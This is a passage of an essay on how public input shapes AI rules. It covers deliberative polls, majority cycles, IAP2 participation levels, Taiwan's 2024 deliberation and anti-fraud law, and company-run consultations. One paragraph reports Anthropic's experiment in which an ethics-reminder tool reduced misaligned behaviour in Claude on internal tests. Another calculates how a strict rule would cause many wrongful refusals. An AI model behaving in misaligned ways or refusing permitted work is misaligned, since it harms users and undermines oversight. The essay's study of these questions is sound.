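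A better reply is that the public can help to write the questions. Before GM Nation? opened, organisers held workshops, mostly with people who weren't active on the issue. According to the Open University, these workshops identified themes such as choice and trust, and helped to shape the questions on the debate's website. California planned a similar sequence for its 2026 consultation on AI and the economy. This answers much of the objection, but it also means that planned methods need open feedback to find out what to ask.

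Holding an open stage before the final questionnaire doesn't answer Chwalisz's point about who is in charge. A company that pays for a forum can hear about a problem in the open stage and still leave it off the questionnaire. The company could reduce suspicion of this by letting an outside organiser choose some of the questions and publishing the ones it rejected.

### Some people decline the invitation

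Planned methods reduce self-selection but do not remove it, because most people decline an invitation to deliberate. Those who accept may be more interested in AI or trust the organiser more.

As with comment periods, this matters less when the majority is larger. A view held by a minority of the population could get 55% if the people who held it were only slightly more than 1.2 times as likely to take part as everyone else, which could easily happen even in a carefully run event. To get 75%, roughly the share in Meta's forum who wanted chatbots to stick to friendship, they would have had to be more than three times as likely to take part. This seems unlikely, given that the organisers invited people directly and weighted the results.

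Organisers can also select for attitudes. If the first questionnaire asks everyone how they feel about AI, a lottery can give sceptics and enthusiasts their proper share of seats, as long as enough of each volunteer. That still leaves out people with no interest in AI, though they may have to deal with a chatbot when they call their bank.

### Confident speakers may dominate

Some political theorists doubt that discussion can be fair among people who are unequal outside it. In *Against Deliberation*, Sanders (1997) concedes that it seems irrational to oppose a process that promises morally justifiable solutions reached through reasons. But she objects, in Scudder's (2015) summary, that forums which accept only rational argument favour people who already have power, including white men, and exclude people who express themselves through emotional speech or rhetoric. The philosopher Iris Marion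 Young made the same case. Research on juries gives them some support, since men and jurors with higher-status jobs tend to talk more.

In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (2017), Siu tested whether this happens in deliberative polls. She analysed five American polls held between 2002 and 2005, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke, how many words they used or how many statements they made. In the discussions of health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each, compared with 13 for white participants.

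Siu also checked whether groups moved towards the opinions of their more privileged members. On average, 52% of groups moved towards the typical view of men, 53% towards that of people with higher incomes, 54% towards that of graduates and 48% towards that of white participants. These figures are close to the 50% expected by chance. People who talked more didn't have more influence on others' opinions.

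Siu's evidence makes systematic domination unlikely in a well-moderated deliberative poll, but it has limits. The averages hide some variation, and in one poll 71% of groups moved towards the graduates' view. The measure records only the direction of a change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Siu works for the laboratory that runs these polls. Trained moderators made sure everyone had a chance to speak, which may not happen at a table in a citizens' assembly.

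The results don't fully answer Sanders and Young, who were also concerned about which kinds of speech people take seriously. Siu found that groups with more white or highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, so less privileged participants were clearly able to argue in the approved way. But a woman who describes what a chatbot did to her son, without drawing a conclusion, might be counted as giving no reason.

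Open feedback also gives a large advantage to confident writers with time to cite research. Nobody interrupts a person who writes to an agency, but officials and researchers often set short comments aside, and most short comments come from individuals.

### A few informed people cannot bind everyone else

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017) that even if organisers could recruit a perfect sample and run a perfect discussion, the group should not make binding decisions.

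Lafont argues that two claims supporters make for such groups conflict. They say that the group mirrors the public, because its members resemble it, and that deliberation acts as a filter, turning raw opinions into considered ones. But the better the filter works, the less the group mirrors the public, because members start out with the same range of opinions as everyone else, then learn things that others haven't and change their minds. If they then claim to speak for the people, Lafont argues, they are "usurpers", especially when the actual public disagrees with them.

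A deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic produced a different result from a survey taken just after the vote. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues report that the poll's participants first preferred a directly elected president to the other options but, after deliberating, preferred one appointed by parliament. The survey questioned a fresh random sample of 3,439 people, who preferred direct election. Either result could be called the view of a representative sample of Australians.

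Lafont also asks why someone who didn't attend should trust the majority of those who did. Some members heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion, and an outsider might well have agreed with them. People can sensibly trust an organisation that shares their values, but they can't sensibly trust the majority of a random group until they know what it decided and why.

Fishkin replies that governments have to decide anyway, and that it makes little sense for them to prefer the opinions people held before they understood the question. In Japan in 2011, support for replacing the state pension with individual funds fell from 69% to 29% during a deliberative poll, once participants had considered the risk they would take on. A government can publish the reason participants changed their minds, so citizens who weren't there don't have to accept the result on trust.

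Lafont would rather inform the whole public than a small panel. In one case she discusses, politicians exploit a horrific crime to demand harsher sentences. A panel that had studied the evidence might resist them, but the rest of the public would be as easy to manipulate as before. She still proposes uses for such panels that don't bypass other citizens.

Her argument against binding power doesn't apply directly to most exercises on AI, which are advisory, but it does limit what officials can say afterwards. If opinions changed a lot, they can say that a sample of the public came to support a rule after hearing the case for and against it, but not that the public supports the rule. The objection matters much less where opinions barely changed. In Meta's forum, for example, most American participants favoured limiting chatbots to friendship both before and after deliberating. The mandate is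 therefore safest where deliberation was least needed, but nobody can know beforehand whether opinions will change.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that it is hard to achieve political equality (counting everyone's view the same), mass participation and deliberation together. Tessler and colleagues explain that a large vote offers equality and participation, but most voters don't deliberate. An online forum can have deliberation and many participants, but organised interests may dominate it. A deliberative poll has equality and deliberation, but leaves out almost everyone.

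The trilemma counts against any claim that one method is best for every purpose. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed to overcome it with Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would be paid to deliberate in their local communities. If 100 million people met in groups of ten, they would need ten million moderators, which is one reason the Stanford lab has developed software to moderate discussions. Most people would also have to accept the invitation, because if only the most interested did, the event would have deliberation and many participants but lose equality.

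*Connecting Voices* (2026) suggests using different methods for different jobs. It distinguishes "mini-publics", small groups that deliberate in depth, from "maxi-publics", large consultations open to a broader but less informed population. A developer could ask everyone what has gone wrong with chatbot companions and have a small representative group weigh the remedies. But most of the people who raised the problems would then have no part in weighing the remedies, so the developer should report the two results separately.

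### When every option loses

Even with a perfect sample, full information and a fair discussion, a planned method may return no answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a speech in favour of banning abortion. It could refuse, give both sides or answer as asked. The public divides into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants chatbots to keep out of politics | Refuse | Give both sides | Answer as asked |
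| Wants balance, but also a useful tool | Give both sides | Answer as asked | Refuse |
| Dislikes unrequested lectures | Answer as asked | Refuse | Give both sides |

Two of the three groups prefer refusing over giving both sides, two prefer giving both sides over answering as asked, and two prefer answering as asked over refusing. So whichever response the developer chooses, there is another that two-thirds of the public would prefer.

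This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. Counting first choices and averaging the ranks both give a three-way tie.

An organiser could hide the problem by holding two votes in a row. If people first choose between refusing and giving both sides, refusing wins, then loses to answering as asked. If they first choose between giving both sides and answering as asked, giving both sides wins, then loses to refusing. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so an organiser who knew the rankings could pick the result by picking the order, and then announce that it had two-thirds support.

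Deliberation can help if it leads people to see the options as points on a common scale. Here the obvious scale is how far the chatbot goes along with the request, from refusing, through giving both sides, to answering as asked. The first two groups fit this scale because each likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. The third group doesn't, because it ranks the middle option last. If discussion persuaded that group that a balanced answer is better than a refusal, giving both sides would beat each alternative by two to one, without anyone changing their first choice.

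Rankings that fit a common scale in this way are called single-peaked. If everyone's rankings do, a majority cycle is impossible, and the favourite option of the person in the middle wins (with an odd number of people). List and colleagues measure how close a group comes:

*S* = *m* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of people and *m* is the largest number of people whose rankings all fit a single scale. In the example *S* is 2/3, the lowest possible value with three options and no ties. A cycle becomes less likely as *S* rises.

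The researchers examined 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. On average, *S*, the share of people whose rankings fitted one scale, rose by 0.10. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on sharing property-tax revenue among towns around New Haven, Connecticut. People came to agree more on what the disagreement was about, but not always on which option was best, since first choices became more divided on nine of the 13 issues.

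*S* also rose more among participants who knew the most at the end (0.15) than among those who knew the least (0.05), which suggests that learning contributed to the rise. An experiment in New Haven supports this. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. For each half, *S* on tax revenue rose mostly or entirely during the session in which they discussed it, so the discussions and expert panels evidently raised it more than reading at home did.

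The effect appeared only on issues that had received little or moderate public attention, where *S* rose by 0.13 on average. On three prominent issues, including the Australian republic and the future of the British monarchy, *S* didn't rise. Deliberation may therefore help more with questions like how long a chatbot should remember conversations than with questions people already argue about, like whether AI should replace workers.

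The study also doesn't show deliberation breaking a cycle, because on all 13 issues one option already beat or tied with every other before anyone deliberated. It did find that deliberation makes rankings more orderly, which should make cycles rarer. Nine of the 13 issues concerned Texas electricity companies, and Fishkin is one of the four researchers. Questions about AI may be harder to put on one scale, because people judge a chatbot partner by its honesty, its effect on the user and the user's freedom, and these can favor different answers.

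A result with no majority can still be usable if people judge the options on a common scale. When Meta's 2023 forum asked how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, no option won a majority, and Americans' most popular choice after deliberating was a single notice at registration. If everyone preferred options closer to their own favourite on that scale, periodic reminders would beat a single notice by about 56% to 39%, and would beat constant notices by much more. The forum asked only for people's favourite, so it is an assumption that their other preferences follow this pattern. Organisers could check it by asking for a full ranking and publishing the result for each pair of options.

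### Clear, legitimate and correct

A mandate can be clear without being legitimate. If a company held an excellent deliberative poll of American adults about how chatbots should treat teenagers in Kenya, the result might pass all four tests, but American adults have no obvious right to decide the matter. A legislature, by contrast, has the authority to pass a law even when the public is evenly divided on the subject and public input gives it no clear mandate.

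People on the losing side also need a reason to accept a decision. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent, and Fulay and colleagues cite research suggesting that it depends more on whether people think the process was fair than on the outcome alone. Clear numbers may not be enough to secure it. A man who loses his chatbot companion because 75% of a sample disapproved may reasonably ask whether anyone heard from people like him. In a comment period, he could at least have told the company what the companion meant to him, though his comment would not have changed the percentage.

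A decision can be clear and legitimate but still wrong. Lafont points out that considered public opinion on contested issues differs greatly between countries and changes over time, so it can't always be right. Deliberation may improve people's judgment by correcting factual mistakes, but the briefing can contain errors, and even well-informed people can undervalue the interests of a minority.

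## How officials and developers turn public input into rules

Even when a clear majority agrees, officials or company staff still have to draft a rule, check that it is workable and lawful, decide whether to adopt it, and tell participants what they decided. They can change the result at every step, and participants rarely see them do it.

### From a majority to a text

In Meta's 2023 forum, about three-quarters of participants in each country wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship. A developer who agreed would still have to decide whether the limit covers a love scene in a user's novel, whether adults can switch it off, and whether a friendly chatbot may tell someone that it missed them. One drafter might write that the model never claims romantic feelings for a user. Another could cite the same majority for a much broader rule, that the model declines all romantic roleplay.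 Drafters can at least mark which parts of the text came from participants and which are their own guesses.

Feasibility tests show how often a model would wrongly refuse conversations under a rule. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a romance between the user and the chatbot, and that a model trained on the stricter rule recognises 95% of these but mistakes 1% of other conversations for romance. In a million conversations, it would correctly decline 950 and mistakenly decline 9,990, perhaps including some in which widowers describe their marriages. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. The developer might sensibly narrow the rule, but the people who voted for it did not say how many mistakes they would accept.

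Legislators also have to consider whether they can legally pass the rule. In the United States, a ban on romantic chatbots for adults would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge, while a requirement to disclose that the chatbot is a machine would probably be easier to defend.

A decision-maker can have good reasons to refuse or change a popular proposal, as OpenAI did with tailored political messages. But a decision-maker who heavily revises a proposal should show the new version to some of the participants, or to a new sample of people, before claiming their support.

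A useful reply to the public lists each proposal, states whether the decision-maker adopted, amended, postponed or refused it, and gives the reason. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, said in a conversation on archive.tw (2025) that the Taiwanese government guarantees to answer citizens' initiatives within 60 days, and that during the pandemic it sometimes answered within 24 hours. Tang believes quick answers build trust and make people more willing to make another proposal.

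### How much power an organiser promises

The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body, uses a five-step scale to rank the promises organisers make. The last column applies each step to an invented case.

| Level | What the organiser promises | What a developer might promise about romantic chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | To publish its rule and explain it |
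| Consult | To listen, and to report how the input affected the decision | To read comments on a draft rule and publish a reply |
| Involve | To make sure that people's concerns shape the options | To draw up the options after hearing from users and parents |
| Collaborate | To work out solutions with the public and adopt its advice as far as possible | To write the rule with a panel and explain any departure from the panel's text |
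| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | To adopt whichever rule wins the vote |

Even "consult" includes reporting what difference the input made, so a government that leaves comments unanswered has done less than consult. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) use a similar list of four types (informing, consulting, involving and co-creating) and find that most civic technology falls into the types with less accountability.

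A higher level on the scale isn't always better. An agency that promised to adopt whatever most commenters wanted would let whichever campaign sent the most letters decide. The scale describes only how much power the organiser gives participants, who may represent nobody but themselves.

Aviv Ovadya and colleagues developed a related framework, called democracy levels, for organisations that build AI. At the lowest level, the organisation decides alone. As the levels rise, a democratic process goes from advising the organisation to making binding decisions, and near the top the public also controls which questions the process takes up. IAP2's scale has no separate step for control of the agenda. This control matters because without it, a company could promise to obey every public vote but never hold one on its most profitable product. The best-known exercises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic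 sit near the bottom of the framework, since the public gave advice on subjects the companies had picked.

### The duty to consider comments

US federal agencies can't freely choose their level of public participation when they make binding rules. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider and respond to significant comments.

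An agency can adopt a rule that 90% of commenters oppose if it answers their main points, but it can lose in court for ignoring a single good one. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put a federal air-pollution plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one objection properly. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

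The duty to respond therefore protects the main strength of comment periods, which is that one person can point out a problem everyone else missed. If a speech therapist were the only person to warn that a proposed ban on emotional language would disable a tool for autistic pupils, the agency would have to address her warning. But officials who only ask for ideas, as the White House did for its AI Action Plan, don't have to respond to commenters in this way.

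### Taiwan's deliberation and its law on fraudulent advertising

Taiwan looks like the best example of public deliberation on AI leading to a law. On 23 March 2024 its digital ministry held an online deliberative poll on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". A Taiwanese university ran it with the Stanford lab that worked on Meta's forums.

According to *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers from an official government line and received 1,760 valid replies, a rate of less than 1%. They chose people from this group to match the population by sex, age and region. Seven experts reviewed the briefing. In an afternoon session, 447 people met in 44 online groups, 12 of them for people who worked in digital industries, and questioned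 a panel of eight experts.

The group was less typical than this procedure suggests. The organisers wanted about half the participants to use a computer or the internet at work, as 54% of Taiwan's workers do. Among the 436 who completed both surveys, 93% used one or the other at work, and about 88% had been to college. The weighting covered sex, age and region, so it couldn't correct for either imbalance.

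The survey also did not settle its opening topic. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, presents that topic as a choice between stronger self-regulation by platforms and stronger government supervision. After the deliberation, 85% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both statements.

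About 86% of participants wanted substantial fines for platforms that damage information integrity by misusing AI. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%, by far the largest change. Participants had evidently taken in some of the objections.

Tang, the minister in charge, credits the event with much more. According to Tang, more than 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of policies and the rest could live with it, and "so, it became law". In the conversation on archive.tw, Tang says language models processed the groups' transcripts during the event and drafted a package that would leave nobody very unhappy, which the organisers then read back to participants. Tang's examples of the policies are digital signatures from identified advertisers, liability for platforms that carry unsigned scam advertisements, and slower connections to foreign platforms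 that refuse liability. Tang says the legislature received the package and passed a law on digital signatures in May and an anti-fraud law in July.

Both laws were in preparation before the deliberation began. The Executive Yuan's *Next-generation anti-fraud strategy guidelines, version 1.5* (2024) records that the Cabinet adopted an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 and expanded it in May 2023. By October 2023, platforms already had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay a fine, according to the Taipei Times (2023). On 8 March, two weeks before the event, the Taipei Times (2024) quoted Tang urging legislators to pass the amendments on electronic signatures quickly to make impersonation harder. On 22 March, the day before the event, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Interior Ministry was drafting a special anti-fraud law and planned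 to submit it in late April.

The remaining steps stayed close to that schedule. On 9 May, 47 days after the deliberation, the Cabinet approved bills that would, among other things, require social media platforms to remove scam advertisements (Taipei Times, 2024). The legislature passed the main bill on 12 July (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). It came into force on 31 July, and that September the digital ministry named four foreign advertising platforms that had to comply (Baker McKenzie, *Taiwan*).

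The claim in the ministry's own report is weaker than Tang's. The report describes the Cabinet's draft as corresponding to what participants wanted, but not as having come from them. It lists no survey question on scam advertisements or advertisers' identity, and no vote on a bundle. The record on Participedia, a public database of participation projects, lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the event's effects, but no change in law (Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*).

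Participants may still have influenced the bill. Ideas from the small groups could have reached the drafters without appearing in the survey, and evidence of broad support may have helped the bill pass a legislature where no party held a majority. Researchers could test this by comparing the Interior Ministry's draft as it stood on 22 March with the bill of 9 May. If platform liability appears only in the later text, Tang's account becomes much more convincing. On the evidence so far, the deliberation probably added support for a law Taiwan would have passed anyway, and perhaps sharpened parts of it.

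Tang also reports that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025 and calls the problem nearly solved in Taiwan. Scam advertising in general continues. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* that TikTok removed 45,063 scam advertisements between late 2025 and early 2026 after the authorities reported them. Both figures may be right, since they cover different things. Even a 94% fall would mainly be evidence that the law and its enforcement worked, regardless of who proposed them.

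A smaller result is easier to trace to the event, which the ministry had commissioned partly to improve the standards of its new centre for evaluating AI. Eighty-eight percent of participants wanted the centre to test language models for information integrity. On 17 April the ministry discussed this with international technology companies, which were open to submitting their models but don't appear to have made a firm commitment.

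Liu places the event at "involve" on the IAP2 scale. That fits if the participants' own ideas became the package. If they mainly rated options the organisers had written, as most of the ministry's report suggests, "consult" is closer.

In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang that October, Frazier (2026) argues that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals. The Taiwanese survey had the same limitation, even though people deliberated first. If anything specific came out of the event, it came from the conversations. According to Tang, the ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk and invites the people harmed by that kind of system. They are likely to know the harm best, but their results can't represent the whole public.

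### Promises made before the result

Tang said in the same conversation that Engaged California, the state's online platform for public deliberation, has "already pre-committed to accepting deliberative results". It first took up wildfires, then asked public servants for ideas on government efficiency, and in 2026 turned to AI and the economy.

A promise to accept the public's recommendations is more useful than praise for them afterwards, because officials commit before they see what the recommendations are. But "accepting" could mean carrying them out, which IAP2 would call empowering people, or merely receiving them. A better pledge would name the decision that is open, the agency that will reply and the date of its reply. It would also acknowledge what a governor's office can't promise, such as legislators' votes for a bill.

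The campaign Citizens' Track on AI is still seeking a commitment at the United Nations to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. The non-profit Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and the campaign's supporters include research institutes and assembly organisers. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. By September it was designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

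In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of national governments and the leading AI companies. Independence would stop those with most at stake from steering the questions, but it would also mean that nobody with the power to slow AI development had agreed to listen. The UN dialogue has a similar weakness. It discusses policy but doesn't make law, so even if citizens persuaded everyone in the room, governments would still need to act at home.

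### When the developer runs the process

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews the purpose, design and results of deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. These three aspects are worth checking in any company's exercise, because the company usually writes the question, pays for the process and decides the outcome.

A company that pays for a public consultation controls the agenda and can hire a different organiser next time, which gives the current one a reason not to embarrass it. A company that makes the final decision can adopt only the recommendations it already agreed with and announce that it has listened. The visible effect on a company's rules can be small. For example, Anthropic credited Collective Constitutional AI with one principle in Claude 3's constitution, on disability rights.

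Several companies could pay into a common fund and let an outside body award the contracts, so that organisers depend less on any one company. Each company would still make the final decision, since it can hardly give that up while it is legally responsible for its product.

Some of the early difficulties arose inside the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) reports interviews with nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The lab staff saw participation as a way to make technology benefit society, but they used it only occasionally and had no shared terms or standards for it. Participation took time and money, managers had other priorities, and commercial secrecy limited what staff could do. Some staff felt cut off from the teams that built the products. In the months before the report came out, Microsoft laid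 off its ethics and society team and Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team.

Twelve interviews from 2023 can't show how these companies work now. Rose, who was at Meta, similarly recalls that many projects in that period were "nice to have" and stayed apart from the main decisions. He believes that the incentives have changed, because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk. According to the interviews, it was hard to organise participation for a general-purpose model, which has no single use, and this has probably become harder since 2023. A hospital can ask its patients about a diagnostic tool, but the developer of a chatbot that writes wills, tutors children and comforts the bereaved has no obvious group to ask.

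Anthropic's latest consultations are with people it selected. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions the company held in 2026 with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. They talked about how good character forms and how it might withstand pressure. Anthropic hopes the conversations will inform the values it trains into Claude, the behaviours it tests and Claude's constitution. It plans to consult legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

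One session has already led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation stressed that a mentor can act as an external conscience when someone is under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions. When Anthropic built the tool into the model's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The company doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. It could find out by having the tool return a neutral sentence in some runs.

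This idea didn't need a representative sample, because tests can show whether it works, but that reasoning doesn't apply to value judgments. If the clergy advised that Claude should discourage divorce, Anthropic could not present that as what the public wants, or even as what the members of their faiths want. The company doesn't claim otherwise, and has said it won't align Claude with any one tradition. But it chose whom to invite, and its announcement doesn't name the participants or record where they disagreed, so outsiders can't tell whose advice it followed.

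Critics suspect that much of this is public relations. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that words like "participation" and "democracy" suggest legitimacy, which may appeal to companies that want to repair their reputations. It also noted that many of the largest companies were lobbying over AI regulation at the same time. Critics also accused the organisers of European panels on virtual worlds in 2023 and on AI in 2024 of "citizenwashing", or using citizens to build support for policies that officials already favoured.

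The companies reply that they are trying to share power. In 2023 OpenAI said that letting people influence the rules of systems like ChatGPT was a way to avoid undue concentration of power. Rose adds that public input leads to better policy and rebuilds trust, and cites a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. That comparison is weak evidence, because Tang says the 9% was the president's approval rating at the time, and Taiwan had a different president by 2020.

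A company that consults people to protect its reputation can still learn that a rule is bad. A fairer test of sincerity is whether the company has ever kept a promise to adopt a result, even though doing so lost it money or good publicity. Nothing that OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic has published about these projects clearly passes. OpenAI deserves some credit for releasing its participants' data and admitting which proposals it refused, since a company seeking only publicity would more likely have hidden both.

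### Matching the method to the decision

Different kinds of decisions require different input from the public, so organisers should choose the method after they know what they have to decide. They should also publish their commitments before the input arrives, while nobody knows who will benefit from them.

| What the decision-maker needs | Suitable method | What to publish in advance |
|---|---|---|
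| To find unknown problems | Open comments, feedback forms, interviews with affected people | Who will read the input, how staff will follow up a serious report, and the date of the reply |
| To measure support | A survey of a representative sample | The exact questions, the sampling plan and the level of support that will count as enough |
| To settle a trade-off | A deliberative poll with options that exclude one another | The options and their costs, the briefing, the counting rule and what happens if no option wins |
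| To word a rule | A small panel working with specialists, then a vote by a larger sample | The legal and technical limits, and who may change the text after the panel finishes |
| To check a draft | Sample conversations that people judge without having written the rule | The draft, the conversations and the error rate that will lead to a revision |

When the aim is to find problems, a single report can be enough to act on. The organiser should therefore promise that a person will read each report by a set deadline, and should explain what makes a report urgent.

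A decision-maker should set the threshold for public support before running a survey. Suppose a company promises to restrict romantic chatbots if it can be reasonably confident that more than 60% of adults agree. With a simple random sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about ±3 points, so the company needs at least 63% in the survey. If it sets the threshold after seeing the results, it can call 61% overwhelming or inconclusive depending on whether it likes the proposal. The company should also publish two wordings of the question and put each to half the sample. If the answers differ by ten points, people don't yet hold a settled view.

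To settle a trade-off, the organiser has to make people choose what to give up. The ministry in Taiwan could have asked who should take the lead when platforms and the government disagree, to learn which one participants trusted more. For romantic chatbots, the options might be a ban, adult access with regular reminders, and adult access without them. The briefing should describe the likely drawbacks of each, including the number of innocent conversations a ban would interrupt. Participants should rank all three, and the organiser should announce beforehand whether it will keep the existing rule if no option beats the others.

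A panel of perhaps 30 people should draft the rule, with lawyers and engineers present to explain what a phrase would do in practice. Staff from the agency or company also need to attend, because otherwise they will rewrite the text later without the panel seeing. A vote by a larger sample then shows whether the final wording has support beyond the people who spent several weekends on it.

Checking a draft rule is cheap, and organisers could do it far more often. They might invent 100 conversations and give each of 200 people the rule and ten of the conversations, so that 20 people judge whether the rule allows or forbids each reply. If they split evenly on a reply, that suggests a phrase in the rule is unclear. If nearly all of them agree on a judgment the drafters didn't intend, ordinary readers understand the text differently from the drafters. The developer can then run the same conversations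 through the trained model to see whether it follows the rule as people read it.
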